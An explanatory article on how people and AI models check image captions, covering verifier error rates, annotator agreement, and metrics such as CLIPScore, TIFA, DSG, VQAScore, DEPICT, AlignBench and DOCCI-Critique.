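# How people and AI models check model outputs together, from image captions to written answers

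## What checking a model's output involves

Checking a model's output means deciding whether a finished output is correct. The checker can be a person, a second model, or the same model on a second pass. Many systems combine these checkers because models produce outputs faster than people can read them.

In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe a picture in detail. LLaVA-1.5 is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its description mentioned a clock on the wall, but the picture has no clock. A caption matches its image only if everything it describes is visible there, so this one detail makes the caption wrong even if the rest is accurate.

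A person could catch the caption's mistake about the clock by looking at the wall in the picture. A second model could judge the caption against the picture. LLaVA-1.5 could also check its own caption, and this worked here. When the researchers asked it whether there was a clock in the image, it answered "No".

LLaVA-1.5 is the *generator* here, the model whose output needs checking. The person or model that judges the caption is the *verifier*, and a model's verdict on its own output is a *self-check*. A verifier that passes the caption with the clock commits a false acceptance, and its *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it passes. Flagging a correct caption is a false rejection, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that the verifier flags. Neither rate means much without the other, since a verifier that flags everything has a false acceptance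 rate of zero but also rejects every correct output.

*Routing* is the rule for choosing which captions a person reviews, for instance only the flagged ones. *Over-reliance* means accepting a model's output or verdict when it is wrong. For example, a reviewer over-relies on a checking model by accepting its wrong verdict that a caption is fine without looking at the image.

### Why checking looks easier than producing

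Much of the interest in automated checking rests on the idea that checking an answer takes less work than finding one. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an equation, which may take several steps to solve but only a substitution to check. The gap is wider for some puzzles, such as the Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. As far as anyone knows, finding one is very hard in general, but checking one only requires following the route. Experiments in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) produced models that verified such cycles accurately but could not generate them. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to chains of reasoning, where the generator has to discover a consistent sequence of steps and the verifier only has to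 go through a given one. The paper presents this as intuition, not as a measured result.

Stating a plain fact is like recalling a name, while checking one is like recognizing the name in a list. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and tested them throughout training. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it.

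Some of this also applies to images. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 caption 500 photographs, picked out the objects that the captions had invented, and asked the model whether each one was present. When they deleted the objects that the model said were absent, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%. Invented objects fell from 14.3% to 9.3% of all objects mentioned, which implies that the model still confirmed somewhat more than 60% of its inventions. The researchers asked only about objects that they already knew to be absent, so a model that always answered "No" would have had a perfect score, and the experiment does not measure the false rejection rate.

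Jin and colleagues explain why the advantage may vanish for pictures. Substituting a number into an equation is a different operation from solving it, and provides separate evidence. When a caption mentions three cups, the verifier knows what to look for but still has to count the cups, and the generator may have got that count wrong. If the verifier is the same model, or one with similar weaknesses, checking becomes a second attempt at the same task, with a plausible answer already given. The clock was a favourable case, since asking about one named object is a narrower task than describing a whole picture. In Jin and colleagues' tests on medical images, models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average.

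Having a second model check answers can improve accuracy if the checker is good enough. *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having one model answer questions about images and a different model say yes or no to each answer. A "no" sent the question back for another try. Accuracy rose on all three test sets, and larger checkers generally raised it more. When a small model checked its own answers, final accuracy on one test set ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% depending on which of five wordings was used to ask for the verdict. Having the model first write and answer its own checking questions brought no gain over the best direct request, and three such questions did worse than one on every test set. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty of the original answer carries over to the extra questions.

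*Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general version of the objection to self-checks, which is that they measure a model's internal state rather than whether its claims are true, so an error that training has consistently built in will survive however often the check is repeated. This seems too strong as a blanket claim, because a more pointed question about the same picture got the model to drop the clock. It is more plausible for the errors that the model kept confirming.

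### The basic loop

In the full loop, a generator produces captions and a verifier passes or flags each one. A routing rule then sends some of the captions to people, who confirm or correct them. The corrections become training data for either the generator, to improve its captions, or the verifier, to help it catch more mistakes.

Actual systems skip or change some of these steps. Zhu and colleagues built one that runs without people. The model scores its own answer under five different checking prompts and returns the answer if the average score meets a threshold. Otherwise, it tries again until it reaches its turn limit. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) describes a loop for training a verifier in which a single model damages a caption, judges it, repairs it and judges it again.

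People can also start after a model has done part of the work. In the human checks for *VCap* (2026), a judge model writes a *critique*, a list of alleged faults in a caption, and people decide whether each one is real. They first compare the alleged fault with the image, without looking at the caption. In other cases, a model writes a label or draft, called a *pre-annotation*, and a person accepts or corrects it.

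If routing sends people only the outputs that the verifier flagged, nobody finds out which ones the verifier wrongly passed, and the false acceptance rate stays unknown. The remedy is an *audit sample*, a set of outputs drawn at random for people to check, including those that the models passed.

Training a model on corrections may not teach it to reject the original errors. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned an invented fact and trained them on a new answer to the same question. The models then gave the new answer, but they still confirmed the old one when asked about it, since nothing in the training had marked it as false. The experiment used only text, but if the same is true of captions, a verifier needs training on wrong captions labelled as wrong, not just on corrected ones. Jin and colleagues found that when a model's verdicts are used as feedback without human review,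 errors it wrongly accepts can persist from round to round.

Human checking also takes a lot of work, and much of that work is wasted if the verdict isn't kept after the task ends. Liu and colleagues propose storing each validated piece of reasoning with a record of who validated it, so that later users can build on the check instead of repeating it.

### A thousand captions

How much a loop helps depends heavily on the false acceptance rate. Suppose, for example, that a generator writes 1,000 captions and 100 of them are wrong. Two verifiers each pass 90% of the correct captions, but one passes 30% of the wrong ones and the other passes 71%.

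| Invented example: 1,000 captions, 100 wrong | Verifier passes 30% of wrong captions | Verifier passes 71% of wrong captions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong captions flagged | 70 | 29 |
| Correct captions flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Total for people to read | 160 | 119 |
| Total passed unread | 840 | 881 |
| Wrong among those passed | 30 (3.6%) | 71 (8.1%) |

With the first verifier, people read 160 captions, and the error rate among the rest falls from 10% to 3.6%. With the second, they read 119 captions, of which 29 are wrong, and the error rate among the rest falls only to 8.1%, so a "pass" from this verifier is far from a guarantee that a caption is correct. The second verifier still does better than chance, since 119 captions picked at random would include about 12 wrong ones.

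In general, if *e* is the share of wrong captions at the start, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the share of wrong captions among those passed is *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)). The starting error rate also matters for the reviewers. If the generator improves until only 10 captions in 1,000 are wrong, the better verifier flags 7 wrong captions and 99 correct ones. Reviewers who have learned to trust the flag would "correct" 99 captions that were already right, which is over-reliance in the other direction.

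Auditing a sample of passed captions would reveal the difference between the two verifiers, but it would take a lot of checking. A sample of 100 would be expected to contain three or four wrong captions with the first verifier and about eight with the second, and with numbers that small, a single sample could easily be misleading.

### When human verdicts differ

People make mistakes when they check captions, unlike the people in the example so far. In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) measured how often, using errors they had planted themselves. They took captions that people had written for photographs and replaced one noun in each with a similar but wrong one. Three people judged each of 984 image-caption pairs, some with altered captions and some with originals. The majority was right for 92.9% of the pairs, and all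 three people were right for 76.3%. The majority passed between 5% and 6% of the altered captions and rejected about 9% of the originals. Some of those rejections were deserved, as with an original caption that called a bicycle a motorcycle.

Usually nobody planted the errors and no answer key exists. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, where they gave each image the caption of a similar image. They couldn't assume that every borrowed caption was wrong, because a caption from one skiing photograph may be true of another. Two people therefore judged a sample independently. From these judgments, the researchers estimated that both people would call 61% of the borrowed captions wrong, and at least one would call 66% wrong. Both also rejected 3 of 50 original captions. A model judge rejected 11% of the originals, above the researchers'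 5% ceiling, and they based their claim on the human votes.

Agreement between annotators substitutes for a known correct answer here, so the way it is measured matters. The raw percentage is misleading when errors are rare. In the invented example, two reviewers who each flagged a random 10% without looking at the images would still agree on 82% of the captions. Krippendorff's alpha, which *VCRScore* (2025) applies to ratings of image-caption pairs, corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

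Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score considerably. Two annotators in *AnimalFarm* (2026) agreed on 96.0% of their verdicts on whether generated images were hateful, but alpha was only 0.562. It follows that chance alone would have produced disagreement on about 9% of the images, which is what one would expect if about 95% of them had the same label.

In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) treat the majority vote as the right answer when agreement between annotators is above 0.667, a conventional threshold. When agreement is lower, they compare the model with the whole spread of human answers. In their set of TikTok posts, agreement was 0.81 on whether a post was political and 0.48 on whether it was intolerant. Agreement on captions also depends heavily on the question. Annotators in *GroundCap* (2025) reached an agreement score (alpha) of 0.84 on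 the objects in one model's captions, but 0.03 on the language quality of another set of automatic captions. This is a reason to limit human checks to things people can point to in the image, as *VCap* does with details such as objects, counts and positions.

A low alpha shows that annotators disagree, but not why. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, distinguish between items that are hard for everyone, stable differences between annotators, and inconsistency in a single annotator who is tired or distracted. All three count as error if there is one true answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that often there isn't, because several answers can be plausible and people's judgments legitimately vary.

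Annotators' errors and real differences of opinion are hard to tell apart from the labels alone. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of how sentences relate in meaning, some apparent differences of opinion turned out to be errors. Agreement between annotators (alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they reviewed their own labels, and to 0.69 after they reviewed each other's.

Whether an image shows what its caption says seems closer to a question with one true answer, though not always. In the test by Shekhar and colleagues, all three raters accepted a caption that described a cat on a bed next to an open keyboard. The object was an open laptop, so whether the caption is correct depends on how strictly one reads "keyboard".

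## Asking a model whether an image shows what a caption says

In *What You See is What You Read?*, Yarom, Bitton and colleagues (2023) checked whether captions match their images by asking human raters, "Does the image present all the details described in the text correctly?" An image can still match if it also shows things the text leaves out. Their test set, SeeTRUE, has 31,855 image-text pairs, each with a yes-or-no label. Three people judged each pair that lacked a human label, and all three agreed in 80% of cases.

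There are four main ways to ask a model this question. Researchers built most of them to test image generators, where the text is given and the picture may be wrong, but the calculation is the same when the caption is in doubt. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example caption "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", which works for all four methods. Suppose the photograph shows a dry dog standing on a beach next to the ocean, so the right answer is "no".

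### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text. CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million images and captions from the web, computes both kinds. Its training pushed the embeddings of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a check. They put "A photo depicts" in front of the caption, had CLIP compute 512 numbers for the text and 512 for the image, and compared the directions in which the two lists point:

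CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0)

Here *c* is the caption's embedding and *v* is the image's. Their cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real pairs gave cosines between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 gives scores between roughly 0 and 1.

CLIPScore can check about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. For literal descriptions of photographs, it agreed with human ratings better than the older metrics, which need human-written captions for comparison. When given an image's original caption and a version in which Shekhar and colleagues had put a wrong noun, it scored the original higher 87.2% of the time.

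Choosing the better of two captions is easier than judging one, because judging one requires a cutoff score, and the right cutoff varies with the kind of image. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is fairly low for a realistic image but high for pixel art.

The bigger problem is that CLIP mostly registers which things a caption mentions, and much less how they relate. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, describe its text encoder as a "bag of words" that confuses "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". Winoground tests for this weakness with sets of two images and two captions, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A method gets credit for a set (the "group score") only if it matches both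 captions and both images correctly. CLIPScore did this for 7.8% of sets, compared with 16.7% for random guessing and 85.5% for people. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, attribute the problem to CLIP's training, which only required coarse matching of captions to images.

### Asking for a yes or no

The most direct approach is to give a vision-language model the image and ask. Lin and colleagues put the caption into the question "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." Yarom and colleagues first trained models on 110,000 labelled pairs, then asked them "Does this image entail the description: …?" When the model's yes-or-no answer is used directly, "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0.

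Neither wording includes the instruction from the human raters' question that all the details have to be right. The photograph of the dry dog "shows" most of what the caption describes, so a "yes" would not be absurd. It seems safer to ask the model the same question as the raters, since wording can matter, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' self-checks.

Models may also lean towards "yes". Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the questions about Winoground images for which the right answer was "no". A one-word answer also doesn't show how confident the model was, since the answer is the same at 51% confidence as at 99%.

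### Splitting the caption into questions

A single verdict doesn't tell a reviewer that the problem is the word "wet". TIFA, the method of Hu and colleagues, can do this because it checks each part of the caption separately:

1. A language model (GPT-3) picks out the elements of the caption, which here are "wet", "dog", "standing", "beach", "next to" and "ocean".
2. For each element it writes two questions with expected answers, such as "Is the dog wet?" (yes) and "Is the dog wet or dry?" (wet).
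3. Another language model answers the questions from the caption alone, and TIFA drops any question on which the two models disagree.
4. A vision-language model answers the remaining questions from the image.

The score is the share of answers that come out as expected:

TIFA = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*a*ᵢ(image) = *a*ᵢ(caption)]

*N* is the number of questions, and the bracket equals 1 when the answer from the image matches the expected answer and 0 otherwise. In Hu and colleagues' tests, TIFA's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. This correlation is 1 if a score ranks the pairs exactly as people do and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

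GPT-3 wrote twelve questions for the dog caption, and the filter removed some of them. If it had kept all twelve, the image of the dry dog would fail two and score 10/12, or 0.83. That may be a fair grade for an image generator, but it is misleading for a caption check, because one wrong detail makes the caption wrong. Anyone who uses TIFA to check captions should look at the failed questions as well as the average.

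The questions can be bad. For the dog caption, GPT-3 wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, once with "beach" as the expected answer and once with "ocean". In a sample of 30 captions, Cho and colleagues found that only 65.4% of TIFA's questions were unique and 78.5% covered a single fact. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" covers both the object and its colour, so a "no" could mean that there is no motorcycle or that it is the wrong colour.

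Cho and colleagues' alternative, Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), breaks the caption into the smallest statements that can be true or false and turns each into a yes/no question. For the dog caption, this would give about seven questions: whether there is a dog, a beach and an ocean, and whether the dog is wet, standing, on the beach and next to the ocean. In the same sample, 97.5% of DSG's questions were unique and 96.5% were about a single fact.

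DSG also records which questions depend on others. Models sometimes answer that there is no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue, so after a "no" to "Is there a motorcycle?", DSG skips the question about its colour. If skipped questions count as failures, the score is

DSG = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is 1 only if the answer to question *i* is "yes" and so is the answer to every question it depends on. The dry dog fails one question and scores 6/7, or 0.86.

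The dependencies avoid contradictions, but they also make some mistakes lower the score more. Suppose the caption is right and the dog is wet, but it is small and far away, and the model wrongly answers that there is no dog. The four questions that depend on the dog being there then count as failed too, and the score of a correct caption drops from 1 to 2/7, or 0.29. Leaving skipped questions out of the average would give 2/3, a smaller drop, but would hide that most of the caption went unchecked.

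The models of 2023 often answered wrongly. PaLI, the best of the three that Cho and colleagues tested, gave the same answer as people to 73.8% of the questions. It matched them on 83.0% of questions about whether something was present, but on only 13.7% of those about written words in the image, because it answered "yes" to almost any image with text in it. Its answers gave pictures from three image generators average scores of 80% to 84%, while people's answers to the same questions gave them 59% to 66%.

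Splitting a caption into questions can also lose part of its meaning. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", DSG generated the question "is the someone talking on the phone?" The answer stays the same if the two people swap moods, even though the caption is about who is angry and who is happy. When Lin and colleagues ran TIFA and DSG on Winoground with three vision-language models, every group score was below the 16.7% expected from random guessing.

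### The probability of "yes"

Lin and colleagues went back to one question about the whole caption, but they read the answer differently. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word before it produces one. Their method, VQAScore, takes the probability of "Yes":

VQAScore = *P*("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no.")

In an invented example, the model might assign "Yes" a probability of 0.6 when the dog is dry and 0.95 when it is wet. A plain verdict would be "yes" both times, but a cutoff of 0.8 would separate the two cases. The method doesn't rely on generated questions, so it avoids the errors they can introduce, and the model receives the caption with its word order intact. With the researchers' own model, CLIP-FlanT5, the method's group score on Winoground was 46.0%, compared with 9.8% for DSG with the same model.

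Unlike the split methods, VQAScore doesn't show which detail is wrong, and one wrong word in a long caption may barely lower the probability. It also requires access to the model's word probabilities, and someone still has to choose the cutoff.

### What replaced these methods

The methods of 2021 to 2024 are now mostly baselines, but the question behind VQAScore is still in use. Ramos and colleagues put it to Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer vision-language model than the one Lin and colleagues built for it. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.553 to 0.628 on GenAI-Bench, a set of generated images with 1,600 demanding prompts, and from 0.483 to 0.607 on another test set. On a third, it fell from 0.695 to 0.658. CLIPScore's correlations on the same three sets were 0.168, 0.057 and 0.300.

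DEPICT corrects a flaw in DSG and its successors, which split a caption into questions and assume that the right answer to each one is "yes". If the caption is "A beach with no dog" and the photograph shows an empty beach, the correct answer to "Is there a dog?" is "no", but these methods count that answer against the caption. In a test with negated captions, the expected answer to 87% of the questions was "no".

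DEPICT has the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the caption alone, and scores how well the two answers agree:

*a* = *p*(yes | image) × *p*(yes | caption) + *p*(no | image) × *p*(no | caption)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "no" from the photograph and 0.98 to "no" from the caption, with the rest on "yes", agreement is about 0.93. The old rule would have given the question a score of 0.05. DEPICT then averages over the questions, giving more weight to those the caption answers clearly, and takes the mean of that result and the VQAScore.

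Ramos and colleagues compared the methods on one current model, Qwen3.5-27B. "Soft-TIFA" here is the average probability of "yes" over DEPICT's questions.

| Method, all with Qwen3.5-27B | Correlation with human ratings (GenAI-Bench) | Winoground group score | Accuracy on a multiple-choice test with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.546 | 64.8% | 19.1% |
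| VQAScore | 0.698 | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 74.5% | 86.9% |

Much of the progress since 2024 comes from better models. VQAScore rose from 46.0% to 75.5% on Winoground with no change to the method, and DSG is now well above chance. DEPICT's advantage over VQAScore is small, and on the other two sets of human ratings its lead over the best older method was within the margin of error. It also needs about a dozen model calls, instead of one, for a caption with five or six questions. For a plain pass or fail, VQAScore with a good model seems hard to improve on. The separate questions are worth the extra calls when a person needs to know what to look at.

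Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that DEPICT also uses the same model to read the image and the caption, so a bias that affects both readings can look like agreement. If the model tends to treat dogs on beaches as wet, it would judge the dry dog to be wet in both the photograph and the caption, and would pass the caption.

### AlignBench: errors that captioning models really make

Most of these tests use short texts, but current models write captions of several sentences, with subtle errors. *AlignBench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from such errors. Six captioning models, including GPT-4o and Llama-4, each described about 2,000 images. GPT-4o-mini also wrote 1,000 texts of three or four sentences, and two image generators made pictures for them.

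Five people labelled each sentence as correct, incorrect or impossible to judge, for example because it mentioned a smell. The researchers gave more weight to annotators who had proved reliable. They reviewed a sentence themselves if one of those annotators, or any two annotators, called it incorrect. The final set has 89,473 sentences, of which 82.7% are correct. Annotators received around $100 for 2,000 images.

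The models scored one sentence at a time, from 0 to 100, on how correctly it described its image. Embedding models produced similarity scores instead. Saito and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. On this measure, 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

| Model that judges the sentences | Average AUROC | On GPT-4o's captions | On captions by Llama-4 (109B) |
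|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (embeddings) | 52.9% | 52.8% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 58.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 73.4% | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Llama-4 (400B) | 76.2% | 71.9% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.2% | 69.7% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 | 81.2% | 72.3% | 78.4% |

Embedding models are close to useless here. Even TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP trained specially on how the parts of a caption fit together, reached only 50.7%. Size and quality matter a great deal among vision-language models, and several of the smaller ones did hardly better than the embedding models. The wrong nouns that Shekhar and colleagues planted in captions are now easy to catch by comparison. GPT-5-mini reached 94.6% on those, but that score is weak evidence of how well it catches a modern captioner's errors.

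With GPT-5's AUROC of 81.2%, a cutoff that rejects 10% of correct sentences would still accept about 51% of incorrect ones, assuming the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. That rate is between those of the two verifiers in the earlier example of a thousand captions, which passed 30% and 71% of the wrong ones.

Some of the shortfall probably comes from the labels. The annotators' raw agreement was 77%, but after correction for chance (Fleiss' kappa, which works much like alpha) it was only 0.28, compared with 0.722 for SeeTRUE's shorter texts. Agreement was lowest on GPT-4o's captions, where errors were rare and hard to see. The researchers resolved disagreements by hand, so a model's score measures its agreement with their final decisions, which a typical annotator may have disagreed with.

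GPT-5 was the best model that Saito and colleagues tested, but their results date from November 2025, and newer models may well do better, though this isn't guaranteed. In Ramos and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored below its predecessors with nearly every method.

#### Early sentences and a model's own captions

Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama-4 gave higher scores to sentences near the beginning of a caption. The pattern held even among incorrect sentences, so the fact that first sentences contain fewer errors does not fully explain it. The models were also given each sentence without its position. The likely reason is that captions tend to open with an overview of the scene, and such sentences are common in training data. A false claim in the overview is therefore especially likely to pass. Giving the models the preceding sentences as context did not clearly help.

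The researchers also conclude that models favour their own captions, and the evidence is strong for Llama-4. The 109B version scored 13.5 points below its average when checking its own captions. On the same captions, GPT-5 scored only 2.8 points below its average, but the larger Llama-4 scored 11.5 points below its own, so another model from the same family is a poor substitute for an independent check.

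The case is weaker for GPT-4o. It scored 7.9 points below its average on its own captions, but GPT-5 scored 8.9 points below its own average on the same captions, so they may contain errors that are hard for any model to spot. Subtler errors could also explain why GPT-4o gave its own incorrect sentences higher scores than Llama-4's.

Averaging the scores of two different models usually helps. The average of Llama-4's and GPT-5-mini's scores beat the better model alone on seven of the eight sets of captions and images, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The exception was Llama-4's own captions, where adding its score to GPT-5-mini's made the result slightly worse. Averaging ten scores from Llama-4 alone also gained one to four points.

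The models were much worse at locating errors. Saito and colleagues gave four of them sentences that contained an error, told them so, and asked them to mark the wrong words. For the best model, only 24.2% of the marked passages overlapped enough with those people had marked. So a low score may be a reasonable signal to send a caption to a person, but the person will often have to find the mistake without help.

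### Errors that recur across captions

These methods all judge one image at a time, so they can miss a pattern in the errors. Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026), in *Symbal*, give the example of a model that writes chest X-ray reports. It may wrongly report an enlarged heart whenever the image shows a pacemaker, because the two often occur together in patients. The error is hard to catch because each report looks plausible on its own.

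Symbal searches a collection of images and captions for such patterns, without access to the model that wrote the captions. It splits the captions into sentences, groups those with similar meanings, and scores how well each group matches its images, using an embedding model or a vision-language model. A language model then names what the sentences in the worst-matching group have in common ("enlarged heart"). Next, Symbal takes the images that came with those sentences, groups them by appearance, finds the group with the worst match, and describes what those images share ("pacemaker").

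To test Symbal, Varma and colleagues planted one recurring error in each of 420 collections, which held 1.7 million image-text pairs in total. Symbal identified both the error and the visual feature behind it in 63.8% of the collections, nearly four times as many as the next-best method. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but they also report that Symbal found real patterns in the captions of four models.

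Averaging over a group should cancel out many of the scoring model's random mistakes, so a mediocre verifier may still be good enough here. It would not cancel out a bias that both models share. If the scoring model also associates pacemakers with enlarged hearts, it will give the false reports high scores, and the group may never be flagged as suspicious.

Varma and colleagues suggest warning doctors about the patterns Symbal finds so that they can review the affected cases by hand. In this example, doctors would read every report of an enlarged heart where the X-ray shows a pacemaker.

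## Checking long captions sentence by sentence: DOCCI-Critique

A reviewer who sees a low score knows that something in a caption is probably wrong, but not what. In *Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions*, Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that also explains the error, and gave its explanation to a language model that rewrites the sentence. *Mismatch Quest* (2024), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, generated such explanations mainly for image generators and short texts, while the newer work deals with paragraph-long captions.

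### The dataset

The DOCCI-Critique test set uses 100 photographs from DOCCI, a collection of high-resolution images of real-life scenes. Fourteen vision-language models described each photograph, producing 1,400 paragraphs with 10,216 sentences in total. Five people, paid $20 an hour, judged each sentence. They saw the image and the whole paragraph, since a sentence can be ambiguous on its own.

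The annotators chose "entailment" if the image supported the sentence, "contradiction" if the image conflicted with it, "neutral" if the image did neither, and "nothing to assess" if the sentence was filler. They wrote a reason for each "contradiction" or "neutral". A sentence counts as wrong if a majority chose one of those two labels.

On average, 97.1% of the sentences in a GPT-4o caption were correct, compared with 45.6% for MiniGPT-4, an older open model. The more sentences a caption has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote twelve sentences per image, got about 95% of them right, but only 64% of its paragraphs were free of errors, compared with 71% for mPLUG-Owl3, a small model that wrote only two sentences per image and got about 80% right.

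Gordon and colleagues don't report how often the five annotators agreed, but their examples include both clear and doubtful cases. One caption mentioned eight flamingos, and all five annotators objected. Three counted eleven, one saw at least ten, and one wrote only that there seemed to be more. Another sentence in the same caption mentioned trees in the background. Two annotators objected, one because the background was "mostly just distant, blurry foliage or land". If the other three accepted the sentence, it counts as correct, just like a sentence that nobody questioned.

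### The critic

The verifier, VNLI-Critique, is a version of PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model with about 10 billion parameters. To get a wide range of errors for training, the researchers had more than 70 variants of PaliGemma 2 write captions, and people labelled these in the same way as the test set. The model learned two tasks from them:

1. Given the image, a sentence and the part of the paragraph before it, answer "yes" or "no" to whether the sentence fits the image.
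2. Given the same material and the statement that the sentence is inaccurate, explain what is wrong with it.

Training took about an hour and a half on 128 of Google's AI chips and cost an estimated $230, so the human labels probably cost more.

For the second task, the model learned to reproduce the longest reason any annotator had written. The longest reason isn't always the best. In the flamingo example, this rule would pick the annotator who saw "at least ten" over the three who counted eleven, so a language model using that reason to correct the sentence would not have the right number. Gordon and colleagues suggest merging the reasons instead.

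The second task also has no option to answer that nothing is wrong, so the model has to name a fault even when the first verdict was a false rejection and the sentence is correct.

The models' explanations are often wrong even when the sentence contains an error. People judged 73.4% of VNLI-Critique's explanations correct on sentences that annotators had already marked as wrong, compared with 73.1% for GPT-4o and 64.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

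### One sentence through the loop

One photograph shows a motorcyclist doing a wheelie in the middle of a street. A captioning model wrote that the motorcycle was parked on the side of the road while its rider did the wheelie. VNLI-Critique rejected the sentence and explained that the motorcycle was in the middle of the street, not parked at the side. Gemini 2.0 Flash was then given the sentence and the critique and told to fix the error and keep the rest. Its new sentence puts the motorcycle in the middle of the street and keeps the wheelie. The error was fairly easy to catch because the original sentence contradicts itself, since a parked motorcycle can't do a wheelie.

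The reviser works from the sentence and the critique, so a mistake in the critique is likely to end up in the new sentence. The loop can also make a caption more accurate by removing detail. In another example, a caption described a young man with one hand on his chin and the other holding his jacket. According to the critique, his hands were not visible, and the revision was "He is looking at the viewer." This counts as a success because people checked only whether the revision was accurate, not how much of the description it kept.

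### What the 0.98 measures

Gordon and colleagues also used VNLI-Critique to rank the fourteen captioning models by the share of each model's paragraphs in which the critic found no error. This ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with one based on human labels. The correlation was about the same when they ranked the models by their share of correct sentences. It measures agreement on the order of the models, not accuracy on single sentences, and other verifiers produced a similar order even though their verdicts on single sentences were much worse.

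| Verifier | Rank correlation with people (error-free paragraphs) | Macro-F1 on single sentences | Share of Molmo's paragraphs judged error-free (people: 31%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNLI-Critique | 0.98 | 0.83 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.97 | 0.74 | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.74 | 58% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.89 | 0.58 | 93% |

Macro-F1 averages a verifier's score for identifying correct sentences and its score for identifying wrong ones. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that passes every sentence would score below 0.5 here. As a verifier, LLaVA-OneVision passed three times as many of Molmo's paragraphs as people did, but it still ranked the fourteen captioning models, including Molmo, in roughly the right order.

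This can happen because a ranking only requires better captioners to get higher scores. If *p* is a captioner's true share of correct sentences, *a* the verifier's false acceptance rate and *r* its false rejection rate, the share of sentences that the verifier passes is

*q* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *r*)

As long as *a* + *r* is below 1, *q* rises with *p*. The weaker verifier from the earlier example of a thousand captions passes 71% of wrong items and flags 10% of correct ones. It would pass about 89% of the sentences from a captioner that is right 97% of the time, and 80% from one that is right 48% of the time. With enough sentences, it would rank the two captioners correctly. But it would also flag about 106 of every 1,000 sentences from the better captioner, and only 9 of those sentences would actually be wrong.

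The formula assumes the verifier has the same error rate for every captioner, which won't be quite true. The captioners were also easy to rank, since their share of correct sentences ranged from under half to nearly all.

VNLI-Critique is much better than this invented verifier, but its totals also don't show its individual errors. It accepted 93% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's sentences, close to the 95% that people accepted. But it found only 43 of that model's 100 paragraphs error-free, while people found 64, so it must have flagged something in at least 21 paragraphs that people found error-free.

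VNLI-Critique's advantage also shrinks or reverses on other data. Its AUROC on DOCCI-Critique was 93%, against 88% for VQAScore with GPT-4o, but it had trained on captions of similar photographs with the same kind of labels. On M-HalDetect, another set of model-written descriptions, VNLI-Critique scored 86% and VQAScore 85%. On chart captions, which VNLI-Critique had not trained on, it scored 73% and VQAScore 84%.

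### What the 46% measures

DetailCaps-4870 contains 4,870 images with three model-written captions each. The researchers ran the loop on these captions and asked people to judge the flagged sentences before and after rewriting. The share judged correct rose from 15% to 61%, so the 46% is a gain in percentage points among flagged sentences only. The captions as a whole improved by less. If the critic flags 20 sentences out of 100, about nine more of the 100 will be correct afterwards. Wrong sentences that the critic passed are not rewritten or included in the figure.

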